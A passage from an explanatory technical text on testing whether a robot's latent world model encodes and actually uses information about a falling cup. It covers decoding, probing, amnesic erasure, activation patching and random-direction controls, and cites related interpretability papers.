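Exchanging latents matters only for a decoder that uses several latents for each frame, as RoboJEPA's does. The edited copy makes re-encoding more informative because it shows whether the encoder distinguishes the two outcomes at all.

If decoded drops appear in 90 per cent of the falling episodes and 10 per cent of the hanging ones, a decoded drop has a likelihood ratio of 9 in favour of falling. The team should count episodes rather than samples, because several samples from one latent are not independent tests.

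The results may also conflict. Suppose drops appear in both kinds of episode, but they remain after retraining and the probe puts the cup near the table every time. Then the decoder is probably drawing the latents correctly, and the world model has wrongly predicted that the hook will not hold. The first row alone would have suggested that the decoder invented the drops.

Whether the cup would really fall is a separate question, which the team can answer by carrying out the actions. The team can also check how accurate the prediction was by encoding the final camera frame and comparing it with the imagined latent. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* (2026) makes a related comparison for planners. It executes each candidate action sequence and checks whether the real outcomes rank the candidates in the same order as their predicted distances to the goal.

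### Decodable information may go unused

Even if the imagined latent encodes the fall, the robot may choose its actions without using that information. Planning takes place without the decoder, so decoded pictures cannot show whether the robot uses it, and neither can a probe. *Learning Intrinsic Dynamics in Latent World Models* compares two encoders from which a probe could recover the robot's action about equally well, using the change between successive latents ($R^2$ of 0.846 and 0.850), but the second had lower average planning success on Push-T.

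Researchers who study language models met the same problem and began to remove information to see what changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the approach, for example by erasing a word's part of speech from a model's internal vectors and measuring the effect on its predictions. Good probe scores did not reliably indicate that the model used the information. In its simplest form, described in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the method takes a probe's direction $w$ and removes that component from the vector $z$:

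$$\tilde z=z-\frac{w^\top z}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w.$$

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists four conditions for concluding that a model uses a feature. The vectors must contain the feature, performance must fall when it is removed, performance must fall more than when the same amount of random information is removed, and restoring the feature must bring performance back. For the cup, researchers would erase its height from the imagined latents and have the planner rank the same action sequences again. If the ranking changed more than it did after a random erasure, that would be evidence that the planner uses the height.

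They could also replace the component with its value from a rollout in which the cup hangs on the hook. This is called activation patching, and it tests whether the component alone is enough to change the planner's choice.

The best direction for reading a feature may be the wrong one for changing it. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) explains this with a simple model, $z=\alpha s+\beta d$, where $\alpha$ is the strength of the feature and $\beta d$ is unrelated variation. If $s=(1,0)$ and $d=(1,1)$, a probe must use $w=(1,-1)$ to cancel the unrelated part. But strengthening the feature changes only the first coordinate of $z$, so the edit should follow $s$. An edit along $w$ would also change the second coordinate, and the planner might react to that instead.

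When a planner compares latents by distance, every number in the latent affects the result to some degree. But the cup's height could contribute too little to the distance to change which actions the planner chooses, especially if the cup covers only a few patches. Any edit can also produce a latent unlike those the model was trained on, so if the robot behaves differently afterwards, researchers need to check that an equally large edit in a random direction doesn't have the same effect.
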